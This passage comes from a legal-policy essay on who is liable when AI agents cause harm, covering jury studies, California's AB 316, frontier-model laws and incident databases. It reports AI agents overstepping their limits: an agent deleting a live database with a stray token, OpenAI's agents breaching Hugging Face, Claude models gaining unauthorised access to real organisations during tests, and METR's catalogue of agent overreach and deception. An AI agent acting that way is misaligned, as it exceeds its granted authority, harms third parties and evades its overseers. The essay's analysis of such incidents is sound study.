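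Describing AI in human terms may also contribute to disagreement. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had people read articles about AI that used either phrases such as "how they think" or phrases such as "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for harms in short stories. Across the 718 people who read these articles, the wording had little or no immediate effect on the rankings. A separate group read articles about the dangers of AI and became more pessimistic about its effect on society, but their rankings of users and developers also hardly changed. A single reading session may be too weak to change these judgments.

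Hou and colleagues changed the wording of the background reading, whereas Carro and Lagnado put the word "autonomously" in the account of the crime itself. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) did find an effect of describing AIs as agents, so it is too early to tell lawyers that their choice of verbs doesn't matter.

All the stories in these experiments leave out most of what makes real cases difficult. Carro and Lagnado's begin with "Investigations confirmed", and readers then learn exactly who decided what. Scott Shambaugh never got such a report about MJ Rathbun. Participants also did not hear from a company's lawyer or have to persuade other jurors, and their ratings did not cost anyone money.

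### What a jury does with the machine's share

Jurors in a real American case cannot assign fault to an AI system, because it is not a legal person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how people reassign the fault they would have given to the AI. The study gave 199 Americans two cases each, from a set that included an AI that deleted a business's data and one that leaked an unpublished manuscript. These mock jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Of those who passed a comprehension check, 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

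Three jurors in the manuscript case started with the same division of blame: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then moved the AI's 15% to the company. Another divided it among the other three in proportion to their existing shares, which raised the victim's share to 12%. The third ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user. Suppose the victim had lost $100,000 and the law reduced her compensation by her share of the fault. For the same conduct, she would be entitled to $90,000 under the first juror's division and $75,000 under the third's.

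In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, at least part of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user. This is alarming only if the company should take on the whole share, a view that Nguyen and colleagues discuss but do not commit to. In 27% of the judgments, the victim or user received more blame than a proportional increase would explain, which is harder to defend.

There is still a case for listening to ordinary judgments. Carro and Lagnado point out that courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm, and who chose the wrongful act is plainly relevant to blame. But Awad and Levine worry that if people blame a machine less whenever a human also made a mistake, juries may put too little pressure on the makers of cars with shared control. They suggest that federal rules may be needed instead. A car maker that knows how quickly backup drivers stop paying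 attention should not get much credit for providing one, though it could argue that a human backup is a real safeguard.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that when a company and a user have both been careless with generative AI, the victim should be able to collect full compensation from either. The victim would then lose less if jurors moved blame from a rich company to a user who cannot pay. The proposal would not help if the blame moved only to the victim, as it did in 24% of the judgments that had blamed the AI.

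Jurors might also adjust their findings to get the payout they want. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues taught some jurors a rule under which a small change in fault could cross a threshold and decide who paid, and showed them the resulting sums. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not learned such a rule. One juror, however, raised a company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it could owe the whole sum, and cited a promise about data safety that was not in the case.

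Jurors in these experiments were fairly consistent about who had done wrong, but they improvised when they had to reassign the AI's share of the blame. Lawmakers could prevent this by deciding in advance who bears that share.

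## How the law treats the claim that an AI acted on its own

Since 1 January 2026, a company sued in California over harm done by its AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025) created this rule by adding one short section to the state's Civil Code.

### What AB 316 rules out

AB 316 defines artificial intelligence as any machine or other engineered system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments. The definition sets no minimum level of autonomy, so the shop's agent qualifies, and it would still qualify if it stopped for the owner's approval before every email.

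The bar applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so in the shop it would cover the model's developer, the vendor and the owner. None of them may assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316 does not define "autonomously", but this probably matters little, because it would not be a defence to say either that no human was directing the system or that the system had goals of its own.

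The first version of the bill contained little else. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would use the bill to exclude any evidence about what an AI did, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). Senators amended it in September 2025, and the final text lets a defendant raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that another "person or entity" was at fault. These provisions are almost exactly what the opponents had asked for. They dropped their opposition and the bill passed unanimously, according to the Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from one of the bill's sponsors to the governor.

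The person suing still has to prove her whole case. For negligence, she must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused her loss.

### Trying it on the PocketOS deletion

Suppose a car-rental firm lost $100,000 because of the PocketOS deletion and sued PocketOS for negligence in California. (Suppose also that its contract allows the claim, and that the court accepts a negligence claim for purely financial loss, which courts often do not.) PocketOS might try several arguments:

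| PocketOS's argument | Allowed under AB 316? |
|---|---|
| The agent decided by itself to delete the volume | No |
| We took reasonable care, with written rules and a product that advertised guardrails | Yes |
| Nobody could have foreseen that it would use a token meant for web domains | Yes, on foreseeability |
| The firm would have lost the bookings anyway | Yes, on causation |
| Railway gave the token full powers and kept the backups on the same volume | Yes, on another company's fault |

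PocketOS can still win under AB 316 if it was careful or the deletion was unforeseeable. If it was careless and the deletion was foreseeable, it would probably have lost even without AB 316. The law changes the result of such a case only if the court would otherwise have held that the agent's own choice broke the chain of causation, as Hart and Honoré thought a free and informed human act could. The rental firm would then get $100,000 instead of nothing. This is probably rare, since the Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won with such an argument.

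PocketOS could also reword its defence from "the agent acted on its own" to "no one could have predicted what the agent would do", using much the same evidence. But the reworded defence is harder to win, because it depends on what people knew in April 2026, and the rental firm can cite every similar accident published before then.

AB 316 also affects how jurors divide fault. It stops a company from blaming the AI but doesn't determine who takes the AI's share. Suppose jurors put 50% on Railway, 30% on PocketOS and 20% on the agent. The agent is presumably not a "person or entity", so they have to move its 20% to someone else. In California, each careless defendant can owe the whole of a victim's financial loss, so the rental firm still gets $100,000 if the 20% goes to PocketOS or Railway. But if jurors move it to the rental firm, perhaps for keeping no copy of its own bookings, the firm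 gets only $80,000.

The Children's Advocacy Institute expects the law to save money even where it doesn't change the verdict, because companies can no longer spend years litigating whether the AI was to blame. That is plausible, but they can now litigate whether a defense rests on the AI's autonomy, which the law bars, or on whether the harm was foreseeable.

An early test may come from a lawsuit over the July 2026 hacking of Hugging Face, an AI platform, by OpenAI's agents. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint cites AB 316 to preempt the argument that the agents, rather than the company, did the hacking. LASST wants a court order against further intrusions, not damages, and OpenAI calls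 the suit "completely without merit", according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

AB 316 leaves OpenAI at least two possible replies. First, the section concerns harm "to the plaintiff", and LASST is not the company that the agents hacked. Second, the computer crime law requires OpenAI to have acted knowingly, and removing one of OpenAI's defences does not prove that it did. LASST does allege that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

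California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit in November, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). On that theory, the agents' freedom is part of the complaint against OpenAI, so the company could hardly use it as an excuse.

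### Laws in which autonomy creates a duty

Two other state laws treat autonomy as a reason for developers to take precautions. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on the condition that it be amended, is due to take effect in January 2027. Both apply to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and place most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

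Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds that the two laws define catastrophic risk identically, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human intervention to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime if a human did it. SB 53 specifies the crimes as murder, assault, extortion and theft.

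Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. They must also report critical safety incidents, which include loss of control that causes death or injury. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but both states require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York. These penalties do not compensate victims, who would still have to bring an ordinary claim.

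The phrase "if a human did it" lets regulators avoid deciding whether a model has intentions. Theft normally requires an intention to deprive someone of their property, and there is no agreed way to establish whether a model has one. Under this test, a regulator imagines a person doing what the system did and asks whether that person would have committed the crime. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Derek Johnson, 2026) quotes Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm making a similar substitution at a Senate hearing in September 2026. He said that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the July hack, they would read like an indictment containing a confession.

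The regulator must still decide what state of mind the imagined person has. Suppose an agent sends two billion dollars of clients' money to the wrong accounts. A clerk who did this by misreading a number would not be a thief, but a clerk who sent the money there and then altered the ledger to hide it probably would be. A sensible method would be to assume the clerk had the information in the model's input and infer the rest from conduct, such as the altered ledger, much as jurors do with a human defendant. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, and it lets the regulator apply the test without establishing that the model wanted anything.

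The word "meaningful" excludes token intervention. An employee who approves four hundred requests a day, spending two seconds on each, does intervene, but a company could not plausibly use her approvals to show that its system was under human control.

A proposed federal law, the AI Kill Switch Act, uses another test. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend, according to a Reuters report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors. That test concerns only the developer's intentions, so it would be harder to apply when the developer had not written them down.

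### "Varying levels of autonomy" in Europe

The European Union's AI Act uses autonomy as one test of which software it covers. Article 3 defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The wording is very like California's because both draw on a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. According to the Act's preamble, such systems have some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention.

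The European Commission set the bar very low in its February 2025 guidelines on the definition. They exclude systems designed to work only with full manual human involvement. A system that needs a person to type in its input still has enough autonomy if it then produces an output by itself. So a chatbot that writes a limerick on request is autonomous in this sense, even if somebody reads every line before using it. (The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.)

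A company therefore cannot show that nobody controlled its system by pointing out that the law classes it as an AI system with "autonomy". The Act later requires human oversight measures for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, to be in proportion to the risks, the level of autonomy and the context, so providers of more autonomous systems have more work to do.

### Careless people and defective products

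Negligence is the most familiar route to compensation, and it concerns what people did. A court would ask whether the shop owner took reasonable care in granting access to her mailbox, and whether the vendor did so in shipping a product that writes to strangers. Negligence is hard for victims to prove because the company usually holds the evidence and there may be no settled standard of care by which to judge its conduct.

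In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence claims over harm caused by AI easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's proven carelessness caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Each country's own law therefore still governs negligence claims.

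Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable without having been careless. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a victim has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. Software, including AI, counts as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how its ability to learn after sale affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes.

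Matthias thought that a lift's ability to change its own settings weakened the case for blaming its manufacturer, whereas under the directive it helps the case for making the manufacturer pay. These positions are compatible because liability does not require blame, but the directive removes much of the practical worry about victims going uncompensated.

The directive covers only death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, and only individuals can claim. Matthias's executive would get nothing for missing his meeting, nor would a rental firm for losing its business records. The manufacturer can also usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Lawyers will probably argue about how this defence applies to a model whose developer already knows that it sometimes behaves unpredictably.

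In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Liu reports that Ohm thinks both negligence and product liability may apply to the July hack. But Ohm urged senators to impose strict liability if an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, so that the company would pay however careful it had been. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, used it to promote a forthcoming bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

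### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral, and Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's policy, which required him to apply before travelling. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

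Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and said it amounted to claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The case is famous because Air Canada supposedly said these words itself, and the Senate committee's analysis of AB 316 quotes a BBC article that attributes them to the airline. The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

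The decision is sensible but does not settle much. It came from a small-claims tribunal, and other courts need not follow it. The chatbot had only given out information, so the tribunal did not have to consider a system that cancels contracts or deletes files.

Air Canada's argument would also have been strange if a human clerk had given the advice, because companies are generally liable for what their staff do at work. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense. Oddly, this means the shop owner could reduce her liability by replacing her human bookkeeper with software. If the bookkeeper had lied to the baker in the course of his job, the owner could be liable even if she had supervised him carefully. If her software produced the same false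 information and counted only as a tool, the baker may have to prove that the owner was careless.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin object to this kind of discount in their 2024 essay *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They point out that liability often depends on intent, so people could escape it by using AI systems, which do not have intentions as humans do. But these systems act on behalf of the people who design, deploy and use them. Ayres and Balkin would hold those people to the kinds of standards the law already uses when it does not require proof of what someone actually intended, such as reasonable care, strict liability and the presumption that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their acts.

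Ayres and Balkin use defamation as one example. An American politician who sues a newspaper over a false story must prove that the newspaper knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a chatbot invents a bribery conviction, there may be nobody who knew about the claim. Ayres and Balkin argue that the rule exists so that fear of lawsuits does not stop people from discussing public affairs, and that a program has no such fear. They would treat the chatbot as a defectively designed product and ask what its makers did to reduce the risk. This seems right about the program, but fear of lawsuits might lead its makers to build chatbots that refuse to discuss politicians at all.

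Their approach is safer than simply treating AI agents as employees. An employer is usually not liable for harm an employee causes on a "frolic" unrelated to the job. If courts copied that rule, defendants could revive the autonomy defence by arguing that the agent had strayed from its task. PocketOS, for example, could argue that deleting live data was not part of a task in staging.

### Making the machine a legal person

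A legislature could make a chatbot a separate legal entity, as legislatures have done with companies. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a future status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. The main attraction is that a victim would have one obvious defendant, with its own fund or insurance, and would not have to work out how the developer, vendor and operator had each contributed to the harm.

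More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018. In 2020 Parliament itself concluded that legal personality was unnecessary, because harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. The Children's Advocacy Institute points out in its letter that an AI has no liability insurance or bank account. The Senate committee quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy's warning that companies which profited from developing AI might use its personhood to avoid paying for the harm it does. Critics express the same fear when they speak of "agency laundering".

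Making an AI a legal person would not have to release the humans from liability. If a delivery driver injures a cyclist, the cyclist can sue both the driver and his employer. But if the humans remain fully liable, the AI's personhood gives victims only one more source of compensation, the money the AI holds. A law could instead require operators to buy insurance, as most countries do with cars, without making their software a person. The remaining argument for personhood concerns the ownerless agents that Leibo and colleagues discuss, but few of those exist so far. Some legislatures, including those of Idaho and Utah, have already decided against AI personhood.

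In California, legal personhood for AI could also partly undo AB 316. The law lets a defendant present evidence about the fault of any other "person or entity", so companies would have a new argument for blaming an AI that became a legal person.

### Crimes that require intent

Criminal law fits these cases badly because most serious crimes require a particular state of mind. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Derek Johnson notes that no human told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not be looking at a charge under the law as it stands.

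A company usually commits a crime through its employees, whose acts and intentions courts attribute to it. An AI agent performs the acts without any intention that a court would recognise, and the employees who started it may have intended only a test. Ohm's substitution is striking because the word "employee" implies an intention that a court would not recognise in an AI agent.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think in *AI Gone Rogue* that recklessness may offer a way round this problem. They point to a provision on people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage. In their view, it could be reckless to run a model that is good at hacking with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world. But recklessness in that provision applies only to the damage, so the prosecutor would still have to prove that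 the access was intentional.

Their precedents have a similar weakness. In one, a carmaker deliberately sent a software update to its customers' cars, and in another, *United States v. Morris*, a man deliberately released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. OpenAI, by contrast, was trying to contain its agents. Above the Law compares the test to a crash test and notes that developers normally remove guardrails to measure what a model can do. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026).

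The excuse may weaken with repetition. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who spoke to Derek Johnson, thinks only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this. That is a persuasive argument about carelessness and perhaps recklessness, but less so about intention, since the driver with epilepsy knows she may have a seizure but does not intend to hit the cyclist. A company that watched its agents attack someone and let them continue would be in a much worse position.

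President Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order can change which cases prosecutors pursue, but not what they have to prove.

### The Federal Trade Commission's view

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against deceptive or unfair practices without proving intent. A practice can be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

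Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, rejected the excuse that an AI acted on its own at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that he also criticised companies for describing agents in human terms to shield themselves from liability. Ferguson wants to try existing consumer protection and product liability law before Congress passes new laws.

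His remark fits a user who orders an AI to rob a bank better than it fits PocketOS, where nobody told the tool to delete the database. In a situation like that, the case against a company has to rest on the powers it gave the tool and the checks it left out. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on Ferguson's remarks, argues similarly that responsibility will fall on the people who designed the instructions and granted the authority.

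Ferguson has been more protective of developers when somebody else misuses their products. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, and the agency set the order aside after he became chairman. His two positions are consistent if he distinguishes between a customer misusing a product and a company's own agent causing harm. They leave it unclear whether he would pursue the shop owner, who used the agent, or the vendor, who built it.

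The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR. Zweifel-Keegan says the investigation reportedly covers the companies' controls on agents, their handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. The agency also planned to seek testimony from executives, according to Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. CBS News reported that the agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. To call a practice unfair, the FTC would have to show an injury to consumers, which may be difficult when the agents' victim was another technology company.

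Ferguson has said that "audit trails tell the real story", which Zweifel-Keegan takes to mean that companies will need records of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Cohen and colleagues likewise advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, because a careful risk assessment can help rebut a charge of recklessness. However, the same document could also prove that the company knew what might happen.

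## When an AI-caused harm counts as new

A company sued for carelessness benefits from calling an accident the first of its kind, since it is hard to blame anyone for failing to guard against something nobody could foresee. That claim is easy to make because any event is new if described in enough detail. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, meant to clear a folder on a spare database server and ran the command on the live one. He stopped it after a second or two, but only about 4.5 of roughly 300 gigabytes were left, and several backup methods turned out not to work. The PocketOS deletion looks like a repeat of this accident if described as "somebody deleted live data by mistake and the backups didn't help", but looks new if described as "a language model found a stray access token and used it on a guess".

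### Whether computers raised new moral problems

Philosophers argued about whether computers raised new problems long before there were AI agents. In *What Is Computer Ethics?*, Moor (1985) argued that computers create policy vacuums because they let people do things for which rules are missing or inadequate. He thought this would keep happening because a computer can do anything that can be described as inputs, outputs and logical steps between them. Often there is a conceptual vacuum as well. For example, before people could decide how to protect a computer program, they had to decide whether it was the expression of an idea, like a book, or a process, like a way of making steel.

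Moor thinks only some wrongs involving a computer raise such a problem. If a burglar steals office equipment that happens to include computers, ordinary law and ethics are enough. A harder case is the bank programmer who transferred the fractions of a cent left over from rounding customers' interest to his own account. Moor calls this ordinary stealing but thinks it still matters to computer ethics, because nobody could see the theft without inspecting the program, and banks needed a policy for detecting such thefts.

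In *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology*, Maner (1996) set a stricter test. He counted a problem as unique to computing if computers were essential to it, it exploited some unique property of computers, and it would not have arisen without them, or at least not in its present, highly altered form. To apply the test, he looked for an analogy with a machine other than a computer that would let people transfer their moral intuitions to the new case. If he found none, he took this as evidence that the problem was unique.

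One of Maner's examples is a hospital in Washington whose computer system broke down on 19 September 1989. The system stored the number of days since the start of 1900 in a space too small for any number above 32,767, and that day the count reached 32,768. The nearest analogy is a car's odometer, which goes back to zero after 99,999.9 miles. Maner rejects it because the car's brakes and engine keep working when the odometer rolls over, whereas one corrupted number can stop a whole computer. The machines do differ in this way, but it is less clear that this matters morally. People would want to know whether the programmers should have foreseen the failure and whether the hospital had a fallback, as they would if its generator had failed.

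Herman Tavani made a more general objection in 2002, and McKinlay (2017), in *Introduction to Cyberethics*, summarises a version of it from Tavani's textbook. Computers have unique features and raise moral issues, but it does not follow that any of those issues is unique. Similarly, bagpipes have features that no other instrument has, but neighbours' complaints about them are ordinary noise complaints.

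Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, agree that none of Maner's cases is uncontroversially unique. They would be surprised if any important moral issue belonged to one field alone. But they think computer issues are new enough that standard theories such as utilitarianism are an inadequate foundation for computer ethics. Deborah Johnson took another middle position, which McKinlay describes as treating computer issues as a new species of a familiar genus.

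The shop's AI agent shows an oddity in Maner's test. The obvious analogy for its lie to the baker is a lie by a dishonest clerk, but Maner requires the analogy to involve a machine other than a computer, and no such machine decides what to write in a letter. So the lie might well count as unique on his test, even though people already know how to judge a clerk who lies.

### The law of the horse

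Lawyers had a similar argument. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, an American federal judge, told a conference on the law of cyberspace that the subject made no more sense than "the law of the horse". Many cases involve horse sales, horse kicks or bad veterinary care, but a student who collected them would miss the general principles of contract and negligence that courts use to decide them. On this view, the baker's lawyer needs to understand false statements and cancelled contracts, and expert witnesses can explain language models. Lawrence Lessig replied in 1999 that lawyers can learn something general from studying cyberspace, because software can control what people do much as a law can.

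Ryan Calo, who doubts that prosecutors could convict OpenAI, proposed a test in a 2015 article on robots. He calls a technology exceptional if its arrival in everyday life requires systematic change to the law or legal institutions, either to preserve the existing balance of values or to replace it. It need not be unique. Aeroplanes are a good example. An old maxim held that a landowner owned everything above her land up to the heavens, which would have made every flight a trespass. In 1946 the US Supreme Court declared that the maxim had no place in the modern world. (It still sided with the chicken farmer who had brought the case, because low-flying military planes had frightened many of his birds to death.)

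California's AB 316 is weak evidence that AI agents are exceptional in this sense, since it ruled out a defence that no defendant was known to have used successfully. The problem of intent is better evidence, because it arises in defamation, theft and computer crime. If legislators had to amend each of these laws, or adopt something like Ayres and Balkin's general rule for agents without intentions, the change would be systematic. But Calo's test is for technologies and is hard to apply to a single incident. Courts might be able to handle one false letter to a baker under existing rules, but not a million of them.

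### Five respects in which an incident can be new

These writers were concerned with different kinds of newness. Maner's hospital case was unusual in how the failure happened, Moor's programmer case involved a missing policy, and Easterbrook and Calo disagreed about whether old principles were enough. It helps to separate five ways an incident can be new. This grouping is not standard, and none of these writers uses it.

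| Respect | What to compare | PocketOS in 2026 compared with GitLab in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who or what took the harmful step | New: a language model instead of an engineer |
| Mechanism | How the harm came about | Partly new: the model went looking for a token, while the engineer mistook one server for another |
| Kind of harm | What the victims lost | Old: live data |
| Scale or speed | How much harm there was, and how fast | Old: nine seconds, compared with one or two |
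| Principle | What rule one needs to judge it | Probably old: reasonable care |

An incident can be new in one respect without being new in the others. Spam, for example, was new in scale. Nobody needed a special law about unwanted letters when each one cost a stamp, but email made unwanted messages nearly free to send, and in 2003 Congress passed an act to regulate commercial email. The senders were still people, and the harm was still annoyance and fraud. But the change in scale created the need for a new rule, so newness in one respect can lead to newness in another.

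Whether a harm is new also matters differently for prevention and for blame. A new mechanism usually calls for a new safeguard, even if courts can judge the people involved by old rules. Railway can learn something about tokens from PocketOS that it could not have learned from GitLab. For blame, a new actor matters only if existing principles cannot deal with it, and the table suggests that reasonable care can deal with this one.

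### What incident databases count as the same

The largest attempts to compare AI harms are public databases, whose editors have to decide every week whether a reported harm has happened before. The AI Incident Database has been public since 2020 and relies on people to send in news reports and other documents. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which contains its current rules, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors decide whether a system is implicated by applying a but-for test like the one used in law.

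A second article about the same event is another report on the existing incident, and so is a later lawsuit or recall. A separate event counts as a "variant" of an earlier one if it meets three conditions:

- it involves the same intelligent system
- it has substantially similar causes
- it does substantially similar harm.

These conditions roughly match the first three of the five respects. Scale and principle are not part of the test.

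If another company's Cursor agent, also running Claude Opus 4.6, found a stray token and deleted a live volume, that would be a variant of the PocketOS deletion. If the agent were running a newer model, the editors would have to decide whether it was still the same system. The guide defines a system broadly enough to include its tools, operators and workflows, so a new model doesn't necessarily make a new system. An editor who assumed it did would record the same mistake as a new incident every few months. Atherton and McGregor also let editors create a separate incident if treating an event as a variant would obscure its historical significance, so an event may have its own number because someone already considered it historically significant.

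Counts depend on these rules too. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) counted 547 incidents in the database in September 2023, based on 2,813 reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 and found that ambiguity makes some kinds of incident hard to index. An entry for November 2025 has the number 1263, so the collection has more than doubled since Dixon and Frase's count. That entry is the GTG-1002 spying campaign, which the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* lists as one incident with 34 reports, although it targeted about thirty organisations. An editor who gave each target a separate entry would have counted about thirty incidents.

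The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, such as injury, a violation of rights, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. In an example from Atherton and McGregor, the victim of a voice-cloning scam is about to send money when a bank employee intervenes. They count this near harm as an incident, but under the OECD's definitions it would be only a hazard, unless the fright counts as harm. The OECD also has a common reporting framework, but lets countries adapt their responses to their own laws and policies.

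The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks that other writers have described and codes each one by entity, intent and timing. The entity that caused the risk can be an AI, a human or something else. Intent depends on whether the risk is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, and timing on whether it arises before or after deployment. By these rules, the lie to the baker would be an intentional act by an AI after deployment, though Deborah Johnson would presumably have coded the entity as human. Any count of intentional acts by AI systems that uses such codes therefore depends on the coder's theory of agency. MIT also runs an incident tracker, in which a language model classifies the AI Incident Database's reports and rates the severity of the harm.

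The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as adaptive, with a "growing rule set". The October 2026 version of the guide expanded the vocabulary for AI agents. Under it, editors should use the "AI agent systems" tag only if a system took consequential steps through tools or permissions, whatever its maker calls it. Editors do not have to tag every old record, so a search for the earliest incident with that tag may miss earlier incidents that qualify but have not been tagged.

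### Incidents that nobody had noticed

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is narrower than these databases. It lists cases in which an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and it had 44 by mid-2026. METR scores each case for overreach and deception. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Deception refers to the steps the agent took to avoid detection or hide what it had done.

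The 44 cases come from several sources and can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, in which it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept the ones it considered most interesting. Companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 were already public, and 21 of those come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. This could mean Claude misbehaves more than its rivals, but it could just as easily mean Anthropic publishes more about misbehavior. The count also can't be compared with the AI Incident Database's, because Atherton and McGregor normally exclude failures that stay inside testing and have no consequential use.

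METR reports that none of the 44 agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence in their logs. That is reassuring about these agents, but an agent that erased the evidence would be the least likely to appear in the collection. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

The date of the earliest known case can move back by months when a developer searches its old records. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, beginning in April. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed. It then searched about 481 million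 transcripts and in August found a fourth case, from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anyone who said in July that no AI under test had ever broken into an outside company's systems could not have known that it had already happened about six months earlier.

"First" therefore usually means the first that somebody detected, recognised and made public. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler includes this qualification when it describes the British tests in which agents invented human identities as "among the first publicly disclosed incidents" of agents trying to deceive identified real people. Most headlines and company statements leave out "publicly disclosed". OpenAI's claim that the Hugging Face hack was a first needs the same qualification.

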